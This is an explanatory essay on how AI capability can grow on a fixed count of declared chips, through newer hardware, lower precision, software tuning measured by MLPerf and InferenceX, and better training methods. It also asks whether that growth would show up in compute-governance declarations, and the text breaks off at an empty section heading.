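# How AI capability can grow on a fixed number of chips, and whether the growth can be detected

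## What a chip count measures and what it leaves out

AI chips are processors specialised for the very large volumes of simple arithmetic that modern AI systems require. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. AI chips are easier to count than most other inputs to AI because they are expensive physical objects and only a few companies design them. A company, regulator or treaty body can record the number of chips and later check whether it has grown.

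Suppose a country declares 10,000 AI chips this year and 10,000 next year. It could still do more with AI in the second year if the chips were newer models, if engineers had learned to keep them busier, if training methods needed less arithmetic for the same result, or if someone had improved last year's AI models without training new ones. "Covert growth" means a rise in capability that the declared count does not show, whether or not anyone is hiding it.

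### Units

An AI model is a large set of numerical parameters. In training, the developer runs the model over a great deal of data and adjusts the parameters step by step. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites figures of about 3 × 10²³ operations for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 3 × 10¹¹ for a single inference. Training therefore took as many operations as about a trillion inferences. With hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can use more computation in total than training. The same chips can often do both jobs, and a chip count doesn't show how much of their computation goes to each.

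A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which hardware performs it. Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. The peak rate on a chip's data sheet is then the car's top speed. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

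Real workloads run well below a chip's peak rate. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language-model training. Parts of the chip sit idle because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak rate of operations. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on the chips' stated specifications.

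### The accounting identity

The computation in a training run follows from four quantities. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, multiplies the number of chips, the peak rate of each, the average utilisation and the duration in seconds. One more factor is needed to cover changes of method:

$$E = N \times H \times U \times L \times G$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ the peak rate per chip, $U$ utilisation, $L$ the length of the run and $G$ the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. Their product $E$ is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by $G$.

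The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new method's result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A model trained by the old method with computation $C$ gets one score, and applying the improvement at the same $C$ gives a higher score. If the old method would have needed an estimated computation $C'$ to reach the higher score, the gain is $C'/C$.

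A declared count fixes only $N$. That number is an upper limit on the chips one training run can use, because some may be serving customers or sitting idle. The chips a developer uses can also be entirely different from the chips it owns, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the computing power a developer uses and the computing power it owns as separate quantities.

### A worked example

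The figures below are assumed, round numbers within realistic ranges. In the first year, the country uses all 10,000 of its chips, which are H100s, for a single 90-day training run. In the second year, it does another 90-day run on the same chips. By then, its engineers have raised utilisation from 35% to 45%, moved much of the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and adopted training methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over the first year's.

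| Term | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Peak rate per chip, FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6× |
| Utilisation | 35% | 45% | 1.29× |
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | none |
| Physical computation, FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1× |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Effective compute, in year-1 FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.2× |

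The first year's run is plausible in size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues put that training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first year's run would already exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

Two of the assumptions are open to doubt. The 1.6× for lower precision is less than the twofold difference in peak rate because some work has to stay in 16 bits, but it assumes that lower precision doesn't make the model worse. If it does, the real gain is smaller. The 3× for better methods is much less certain. It is the hardest factor to observe and accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total. Researchers dispute the rate behind it, and an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 2× the country's effective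 compute would rise about fourfold, and at 10× about twentyfold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the physical computation used for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, partly through chip purchases. A sixfold rise in effective compute is large by that standard, but it would not by itself put the country at the frontier. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, 150 times the country's stock, and its owner can adopt better methods too.

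### Four channels of growth

**Better hardware inside the count.** The example kept the same H100s for two years. If the country had swapped them for 10,000 chips with 2.3 times the peak rate, and the other gains had carried over, effective compute would have risen about 14-fold. This is the easiest channel to detect, because a declaration in H100-equivalents would have risen from 10,000 to 23,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that, instead of using a plain chip count, an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP, in FLOP/s or in total processing performance, which multiplies the rate of operations by the bits in each number. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its threshold for chip clusters in H100-equivalents and also counts memory.

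Even better units leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter enough for inference that Epoch AI published a separate index of inference performance in November 2026 to account for them. Neither H100-equivalents nor total processing performance would change with the move to 8-bit arithmetic in the example. An H100 has the same 8-bit rating in both years, and its total processing performance is about the same at either precision because halving the bits roughly doubles the rate.

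**Better use of the hardware** includes higher utilisation, lower precision, longer runs and a larger share of the stock assigned to training. It can produce quick gains, but they are limited. A country that raises utilisation from 35% to 60%, the top of the usual range, gains a factor of 1.7. Training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a belief in the field that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. Stretching the 90-day run to a full year would give about 4×, but the model would arrive much later and the chips would be unavailable for anything else during the run.

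**Better training methods.** Changes to a model's architecture, training procedure or training data can all raise $G$. The Epoch AI essay suggests that most past gains came from data. $G$ has no physical limit as obvious as the 100% ceiling on utilisation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware limits may slow progress but cannot prevent every gain from better algorithms.

$G$ may depend on how much computation the run uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of computation, $f(C)$, where the new method with $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with $C$. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding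 one. A developer that adds chips every year gets more benefit from such a scale-dependent improvement over time, and an observer may credit all of it to new ideas. A country whose computation stays fixed would see less of this benefit, so multipliers from the largest training runs may overstate what 10,000 chips can gain. The terms of the identity are also not fully independent, because $G$ can change when better utilisation raises physical computation.

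**Improvement of finished models.** The example assumed no gain from this channel, so its 6.2× is not an upper bound. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 on the relevant benchmark. The estimates came from other researchers' published results, and the team has low confidence in any single one. Where a technique required further training, it typically used less than 1% of the original run's compute, which is under a day of work on the example's cluster.

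That compute figure is from 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training (training after the main run) but have published too little about how much computation it uses for the Epoch AI essay to establish a trend. Some techniques also move the computation to inference, when the model produces answers. If a method uses 100 times as much computation per answer, a country with a fixed stock of chips gets better answers but only a hundredth as many.

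### Hidden growth and unmeasured growth

An owner who installs newer chips is hiding growth if they lie about the chip model, but not if they truthfully report only the number of chips because the form asks for nothing else. The effect on capability is the same, but the remedy differs. A more detailed form deals with the missing information, while lying calls for verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules.

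An honest developer could leave the growth in the worked example out of its report. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate of training computation that is accurate to within 30%. The rise in utilisation from 35% to 45% increases computation by 29%, so a developer could repeat last year's estimate and still be inside the margin. For practical reasons, the guidelines also let developers leave out some computation, including exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities a smaller model learns to imitate. A complete and truthful report of training computation can therefore omit part of what made a model good.

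How much an owner could disclose depends on the term. Invoices list the chip models, and logs record utilisation. Erben and colleagues want regulators to be able to see utilisation for the whole of a training run, although current tools cannot separate several programs that share one chip. Neither invoices nor logs record the compute-equivalent gain, $G$. To find it, the owner would have to train models by the old method at several sizes and work out how much computation the old method would have needed. A company has little commercial reason to do that, so an inspector who asked for $G$ might well be told, truthfully, that nobody knows it.

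### Why effective compute is not capability

Effective compute is an amount of arithmetic, restated in terms of a reference method, while capability is what a model can do. The link between them is the observation that, across many models, more training computation has gone with better performance. The identity alone therefore cannot show whether a 6.2-fold rise in effective compute will make a model better at a particular task, or by how much.

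The link also differs sharply from task to task. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. At following instructions, the extra training helped more than a 3,900-fold increase in computation would. On some other language benchmarks it helped more than a 130-fold increase would, and on many it brought no gain. So InstructGPT has no single value of $G$, and an average over these tests would depend mostly on which tests were included.

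The measured gain from better methods also depends on the passing mark. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in an early estimate of progress in image recognition. Old methods can reach an easy mark with a modest amount of extra computation, so the new method looks only slightly better. They might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard mark, which makes better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress. In the example, "3× from better methods" is therefore incomplete without the test and the passing score.

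Erben and colleagues add that capability now correlates less closely with the computation used in the main training run, as developers get more of their gains from reasoning at inference time, data that other models generate and frequent updates to existing models. They still consider training computation the best proxy available before a model is deployed. They recommend a fairly modest use for it, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, because better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of computation can produce.

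## Measurements of the same number of chips after upgrades and software updates

The worked example assumed one gain from lower precision and another from higher utilisation. Engineers regularly measure such gains on real machines, usually by running the same AI model on new chips or with new software. Most published figures come from companies that sell or rent out the chips, and those companies choose which comparisons to publish.

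### Replacing chips one for one

Suppose an owner declares 1,000 H100s and later swaps each one for a newer Nvidia chip. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB200 and GB300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. The table gives rounded figures per GPU from Nvidia's data sheets. (A GB200 module carries two GPUs, so a declaration has to state whether it counts modules or GPUs.)

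| | H100 | H200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit rate, FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak 4-bit rate, FLOP/s | none | none | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 15 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| GPUs in one fast group | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
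| 1,000 chips, in H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A plain chip count stays at 1,000 through every swap. A count in H100-equivalents rises to 2,500 with the move to Blackwell, so it reflects the largest increase in arithmetic speed. But it doesn't change when H200s replace H100s or when GB300s replace GB200s, because the 8-bit peak rate stays the same.

Memory speed matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the parameters they need from memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, gives an example in its *InferenceX Articles* (2026). To run GLM-5, an open Chinese model, with 4-bit numbers, the chips must read about 21 GB per token. Eight B200 Blackwell GPUs in an ordinary server can together read 64,000 GB a second, so a single user could get at most about 3,000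 tokens a second (64,000 / 21). Memory speed sets this limit, so faster arithmetic would not raise it.

The amount of memory on each chip determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each. Storing them alone takes nine H100s, five H200s or three GB300s. Chips that share a model also have to exchange partial results constantly, which is much faster inside a 72-GPU rack than between eight-GPU servers.

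Replacing GB200s with GB300s can improve performance in ways that a count in H100-equivalents doesn't capture. Salvator's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets the Bar in New MLPerf Inference Benchmark* reported 45% more DeepSeek-R1 output from the GB300 than from the GB200 in autumn 2025. Six months later, the difference was 28% per GPU, calculated from the totals in Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results. For training, Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page claims a speed-up of as much as 1.6×. These are all vendor figures, and faster 4-bit arithmetic probably accounts for part of the gain.

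Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, allows a cleaner comparison. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained the same 671-billion-parameter model on 256 Rubin GPUs and on 256 GB200s, and the Rubin machines finished 2.7 times faster. On a much smaller model, with 72 GPUs of each type, Rubin was 1.9 times faster. By those ratios, 1,000 Rubins would do the training work of 1,900 to 2,700 GB200s. CoreWeave calculated the ratios from published results, and the benchmark's organisers have not verified its calculations.

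New chips also need more electricity. According to *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, a report by the German trade publication Hardwareluxx, a Rubin GPU draws 2,300 watts and a GB300 draws 1,400. Nvidia claims that Rubin produces 2.5 to 3.7 times as much output as the GB300. An owner who could not increase the power supply could replace 1,000 GB300s with only about 610 Rubins, which would together produce 1.5 to 2.3 times as much output as the original chips.

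### Smaller number formats

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second, and they take up less memory. GLM-5 reads 42 GB from memory per token at 8 bits and 21 GB at 4 bits. Shorter formats also introduce more rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so FP4 formats limit this error by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

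The evidence that 4 bits are enough for running finished models is fairly good. Nvidia used its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, in all its autumn 2025 benchmark entries for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. The DeepSeek-R1 test requires 99% of the 16-bit version's accuracy.

Training is harder because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024), the model from which it built R1, describes training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia kept some sensitive layers at higher precision. 8-bit training is now well established.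 The 4-bit result is encouraging, but the model is small by current standards and Nvidia sells 4-bit hardware, so it is still uncertain whether 4-bit training works for the largest models.

Total processing performance (rate times bits) comes out the same for a GB200 at 8 bits and at 4, just as it does for an H100 at 16 and 8. With the rate in trillions of operations per second, the GB200 scores 40,000 either way. The GB300 breaks the pattern because its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate:

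$$5{,}000 \times 8 = 40{,}000 \qquad\qquad 15{,}000 \times 4 = 60{,}000$$

US export controls rate a chip by its highest score across number formats. Under that rule, replacing GB200s with GB300s raises the declared total by 50%, but the count in H100-equivalents doesn't change.

### Failures and ageing

A stock that the owner may not replenish also shrinks. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives the cause of every interruption over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned stops and faults in GPU memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been

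$$\frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 9\%$$

The true loss is probably lower, because a restart or repair can return some chips to service. But 54 days of data from fairly new hardware can't show how often chips fail in their fourth or fifth year.

If 9% of chips failed each year, 1,000 chips would fall to 910 after one year and to about 750 after three. If the owner still listed the failed chips, the declared count would exceed the number still working. Software that got 10% more out of each chip every year would roughly cancel the loss. Replacing the chips with Blackwell once would more than offset many years of failures.

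### What MLPerf holds fixed

The best public evidence on the effect of software updates comes from MLPerf Inference, a benchmark that compares how fast systems run the same AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons organises the benchmark and publishes new results about every six months (MLCommons, 2026). Version 5.1 came out in September 2025, 6.0 in April 2026 and 6.1 in September 2026.

In the benchmark's closed division, every company runs the same model on the same questions and must reach the same accuracy, but chooses its own chips, number format and serving software. The server test also limits waiting time. For DeepSeek-R1, in 99% of cases, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and later tokens must take no more than 80 milliseconds each on average. An offline test has no such limits and measures the system's maximum throughput.

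The organisers also try to stop entrants from gaining speed by giving worse answers. In its notes on version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) describes a new test that measures speed on easy summaries and accuracy on hard problems. Entrants must show that their system stays accurate at its fast settings and that its answers are within 10% of the usual length.

Because the model and the required accuracy stay the same, a higher MLPerf score means more answers of about the same quality, not a more capable model. An owner can get better answers by using some of the extra output to let the model think for longer, but MLPerf does not measure that.

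### A 2.77-fold gain in six months

The largest software gain in version 6.0 came from DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300. Nvidia published this comparison, with results in tokens per second per GPU:

| Model and test | v5.1 | v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

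Secondary reports disagree on whether the 2.77× gain was measured on the GB300 or the B200. The benchmark entries point to the GB300. *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, by Nebius, the cloud company that submitted the new result, lists it as 64,510 tokens a second on eight GPUs of a GB300 rack, or 8,064 per GPU. The company's B200 server produced 6,462 per GPU on the same test. Nebius states that MLCommons verified both results. The earlier entry used a rack-scale system, so the comparison with eight GPUs is not exact, but Nebius also ran a full rack of 72 GPUs and got 7,994 per GPU, a gain of 2.75×.

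Much of the 2.77× gain came from fixing a weakness in the first attempt. In version 5.1, the GB300 produced only half as much under the server test's time limits as it did offline. By version 6.0, it produced 82% as much. The total gain is the product of a 1.68× rise in offline output and a 1.65× gain from narrowing that gap. Closing the rest of the gap would multiply server output by only about another 1.2.

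The gain was far smaller for Lambda, another cloud company. Its B200 server produced up to 9% more output in version 6.0 than Lenovo's entry in version 5.1, the best comparable one. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a single GPU. Lambda attributes the difference entirely to newer software.

The newness of the chip and model seems to explain only part of the difference in gains. Version 5.1 was the first round for both the GB300 and the DeepSeek-R1 test, so engineers had had little time to tune either, and the older Llama 3.1 405B gained much less on the same GB300. But the Llama 3.1 8B test was also new in version 5.1, and it gained only 9%. Model size may matter as much as age. DeepSeek-R1 has to run across several GPUs, so engineers can improve scheduling and communication, and they have much less of this to improve when a model fits on one GPU.

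The gains were still continuing in September 2026. Nvidia claims a gain of up to 1.6× from software between versions 6.0 and 6.1, and Hardwareluxx reports a gain of up to 36% for Intel. Multiplying 2.77 by 1.6 would not give a reliable total for any one model, because "up to" figures describe the best case.

electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), an article on a small Russian site that relays MLCommons figures, puts the best DeepSeek-R1 server result at 5.7 times the best of a year earlier, per chip. That figure combines new chips, lower precision and better software. If the earlier best was the GB300's 2,907, then software on unchanged GB300s had already supplied 2.77× by April. The other 2.1× came later, from a mixture of Rubin chips, lower precision and further software work.

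### How software gets more from a chip

Nvidia credits the server and offline gains on DeepSeek-R1 to faster kernels and better balancing of work between GPUs. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, for instance to multiply two matrices. Conventional software runs thousands of kernels one after another. Each starts up, reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back for the next kernel to read. Engineers can fuse two kernels into one that does both steps and keeps the intermediate result on the chip, so the GPU does the same arithmetic but spends less time waiting.

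Balancing reduces a different kind of waiting by spreading long requests evenly across GPUs. Some users send long documents and others send one-line questions. If several long documents land on one GPU, the other GPUs may have to wait for it to finish before they can all go on to the next step.

Nvidia lists some other techniques for a harder, interactive version of the DeepSeek-R1 test that MLCommons added in version 6.0. In that test, tokens can take no more than 15 milliseconds each on average.

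One of these techniques separates prompt processing from generation. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the chip's arithmetic rate limits the speed. It generates the answer one token at a time, and memory usually limits the speed of that step. When both jobs share a GPU, one user's long prompt can delay another user's answer. Operators can instead give each job its own group of GPUs and tune each group separately. The first group processes the prompt and sends its stored intermediate results over the network to the second, which generates the answer.

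Expert parallelism applies to models that consist of many specialised parts, or experts, and use only a few for each token. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. A GPU that holds many experts has to load many sets of parameters and use each for only a few tokens. Spreading the experts over a whole rack lets each GPU load only a few and use them for tokens from many users. The tokens then have to travel between GPUs, so the technique depends on fast links, which a count of chips does not include.

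With multi-token prediction, a small extra module guesses up to three tokens ahead. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. When the guesses are right, the GPUs load the model's parameters once and get several tokens instead of one. Checking takes extra arithmetic, but the GPUs have spare arithmetic capacity when they serve few users. MLCommons forbids entrants to retrain the module. It introduced this kind of guessing in version 6.0 for the interactive test only, so multi-token prediction does not explain the 2.77× on the server test.

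### A benchmark that runs every night

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, introduced a second series of measurements because serving software changes too quickly for occasional tests to keep up. Their benchmark, now called InferenceX, runs every night on hundreds of chips with current open-source software. It depends less on vendors than MLPerf does, though AMD and Nvidia provided hardware and suggested settings.

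MLPerf sets fixed time limits, while InferenceX measures the trade-off between speed for each user and total output across a range of speeds. In one configuration, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A figure for output per chip therefore means little without the speed per user. An owner who can tolerate slow answers, perhaps because the users are other programs working overnight, can get far more output from the same chips without new software.

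The series also includes a large gain on an older chip, the B200. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that combines all the steps of generating a token into a single, continuously running kernel. On eight B200s, it generated 340 tokens a second for one user. The previous record for that test was 181, set on a rack of newer GB300s that also had the advantage of using 4-bit numbers, while TileRT used 8-bit ones. The B200 could evidently serve a single user much faster than earlier software had allowed.

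TileRT reaches that speed while serving only one request at a time on each server. Its total output of 160 tokens a second per GPU was below the 240 that the GB300s achieved with 12 requests at once. It also supports only a few models, because engineers have to rebuild much of it for each new design. According to SemiAnalysis, AI coding agents can help with routine tuning, but new kinds of optimisation still need human experts.

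### Software gains in training

MLPerf also has a training benchmark, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that better software raised training speed on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the model. The article attributes part of the software tuning to coding agents.

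These gains raise the physical computation available for a training run, so they can lead to a more capable model. The worked example used a 29% rise in utilisation over a year, which is near the low end of Nvidia's range. The high end, 85%, is harder to apply to a real developer because it would raise the example's 35% utilisation to 65%, which is above the usual range for language-model training. A company that has already tuned its own software would probably see smaller gains than those in the benchmark.

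Faster inference can also shorten some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to favor the better ones. If writing the answers takes half the time and software doubles the speed of that step, the whole process takes 25% less time on the same chips. The latest MLPerf Training round includes a reinforcement learning test.

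## Controlled experiments on training methods

Better training methods, unlike faster software, raise the compute-equivalent gain, $G$. The most direct way to measure $G$ is to train the same kind of model twice and change only the method. Researchers nearly always do this with small models, because a frontier run costs too much to repeat just for a comparison. The main dispute is therefore how far the results apply to large models.

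### How an ablation works

In an ablation, a researcher removes one component of a training method (or swaps it for an older one), retrains the model, and works out how much extra computation the model takes to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. At a loss of 5.3, the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about 200 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 3.3, the equivalent choice is among about 27.

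If the full method reaches a loss of 5.3 with 10¹⁵ FLOP and the version without the component needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the component's gain at that loss is a factor of 1.5. For a fair test, the researcher has to retune at least the learning rate (the size of each training step) for both versions, because settings that suit one may work poorly for the other.

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 100,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The current version of their paper, which they revised in 2026, gives these gains at a loss of 5.3:

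| Component | Older version → newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers in a stable range | After each layer → before it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple function inside each layer | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
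| Learning-rate schedule | Various | under 1.05× |

The comparison uses a loss of 5.3 because that was the lowest loss every version could reach. A model with a loss that high has no practical use, so these are gains in reaching a very easy target.

### Gains that do not multiply

If the improvements were independent, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by training a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Based on the product of the individual gains, the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was measured at 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the Transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

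They suggest this happens because the parts of a modern method suit each other. An engine from a 1910s car might run even worse in a modern car than it did in its own, so a test that swaps only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method of calculation. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33× for the four component changes and 7.9× for the LSTM comparison. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×, which puts the component changes fairly close to their predicted 3.55× but leaves the LSTM comparison far short of its prediction. The product of the single gains is too high either way, but it is unclear by how much. A forecaster who found ten published improvements of 1.5× each should not expect a combined gain of 58×.

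The ablations also leave out some important changes. The team estimates from other researchers' work that mixture-of-experts models gave a gain of about 2×, better data up to 3×, and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) about 1.6×. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×. The best-known estimate from the historical record, for 2012 to 2023, is 22,000×, nearly 300 times as large.

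### Gains that grow with computation

One way to close that gap is for some gains to be larger at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, each with its own tuned learning rates. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss $L$ that it reached with computation $C$:

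$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as computation grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

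so a tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the 7.9× advantage at a loss of 5.3 becomes 29× at 4.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, and the choice of optimiser also made little difference to the slope. The team therefore treats those improvements as roughly constant multipliers.

The second scale-dependent improvement they identify is in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times as much computation train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found with their Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. By the paper's formula, the gain from switching to the newer advice rises with scale,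 from 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than by training models. They also assume that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, which is unclear for many models.

### Where the 88% comes from

The team then estimated the total gain over LSTMs at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the computation they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352×, the new division between model size and data 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs. The product is about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, the natural way to split the credit is by logarithms:

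$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log(3{,}360)} \approx 0.88$$

So scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed log-gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

Most of this rests on extrapolation. Judging from the model sizes and the amount of data, the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended its curves by a factor of about 100,000. Even the 29× figure at a loss of 4.4 appears to involve some extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss.

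Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot over that distance. The team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, a change of less than 0.007. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860× if the curves still had to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they did not. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

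The statistical error in the exponents is small, at most 0.001. Tuning is a more serious concern because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but made little effort to scale LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and reduce the 352× figure.

Some outside evidence supports an advantage well above 7.9×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the original 2017 Transformers with the best translation systems of the time and estimates an advantage of 20× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77× at 2017 levels of computation. The translation comparison is a rough check, because translation is a different task and the older systems were not all LSTMs, and it doesn't extend to 2023 levels of computation. I trust the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale much more than I trust the 88% figure.

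The same curves imply slow progress at small scales. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might be worth about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give hardware over ten years.

### The choice of reference

Because of scale dependence, the same series of models can show fast progress or none, depending on which architecture they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more computation but no new ideas. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as computation rises. Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at 2× every year, so its growth rate is zero.

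Both figures are correct. The 63% is how much worse off the developer would be with a design it abandoned years ago, while the zero is what the latest model gained from new methods. If the chip stock and the length of training runs were fixed, the 63% would also fall to zero, because all of it came from growth in computation.

This matters for the worked example of the country with 10,000 chips, where $G$ tripled in a year. That figure used the country's own first-year method as the reference, so an estimate of 3× a year relative to LSTMs would not justify it.

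### Two sizes of nanoGPT

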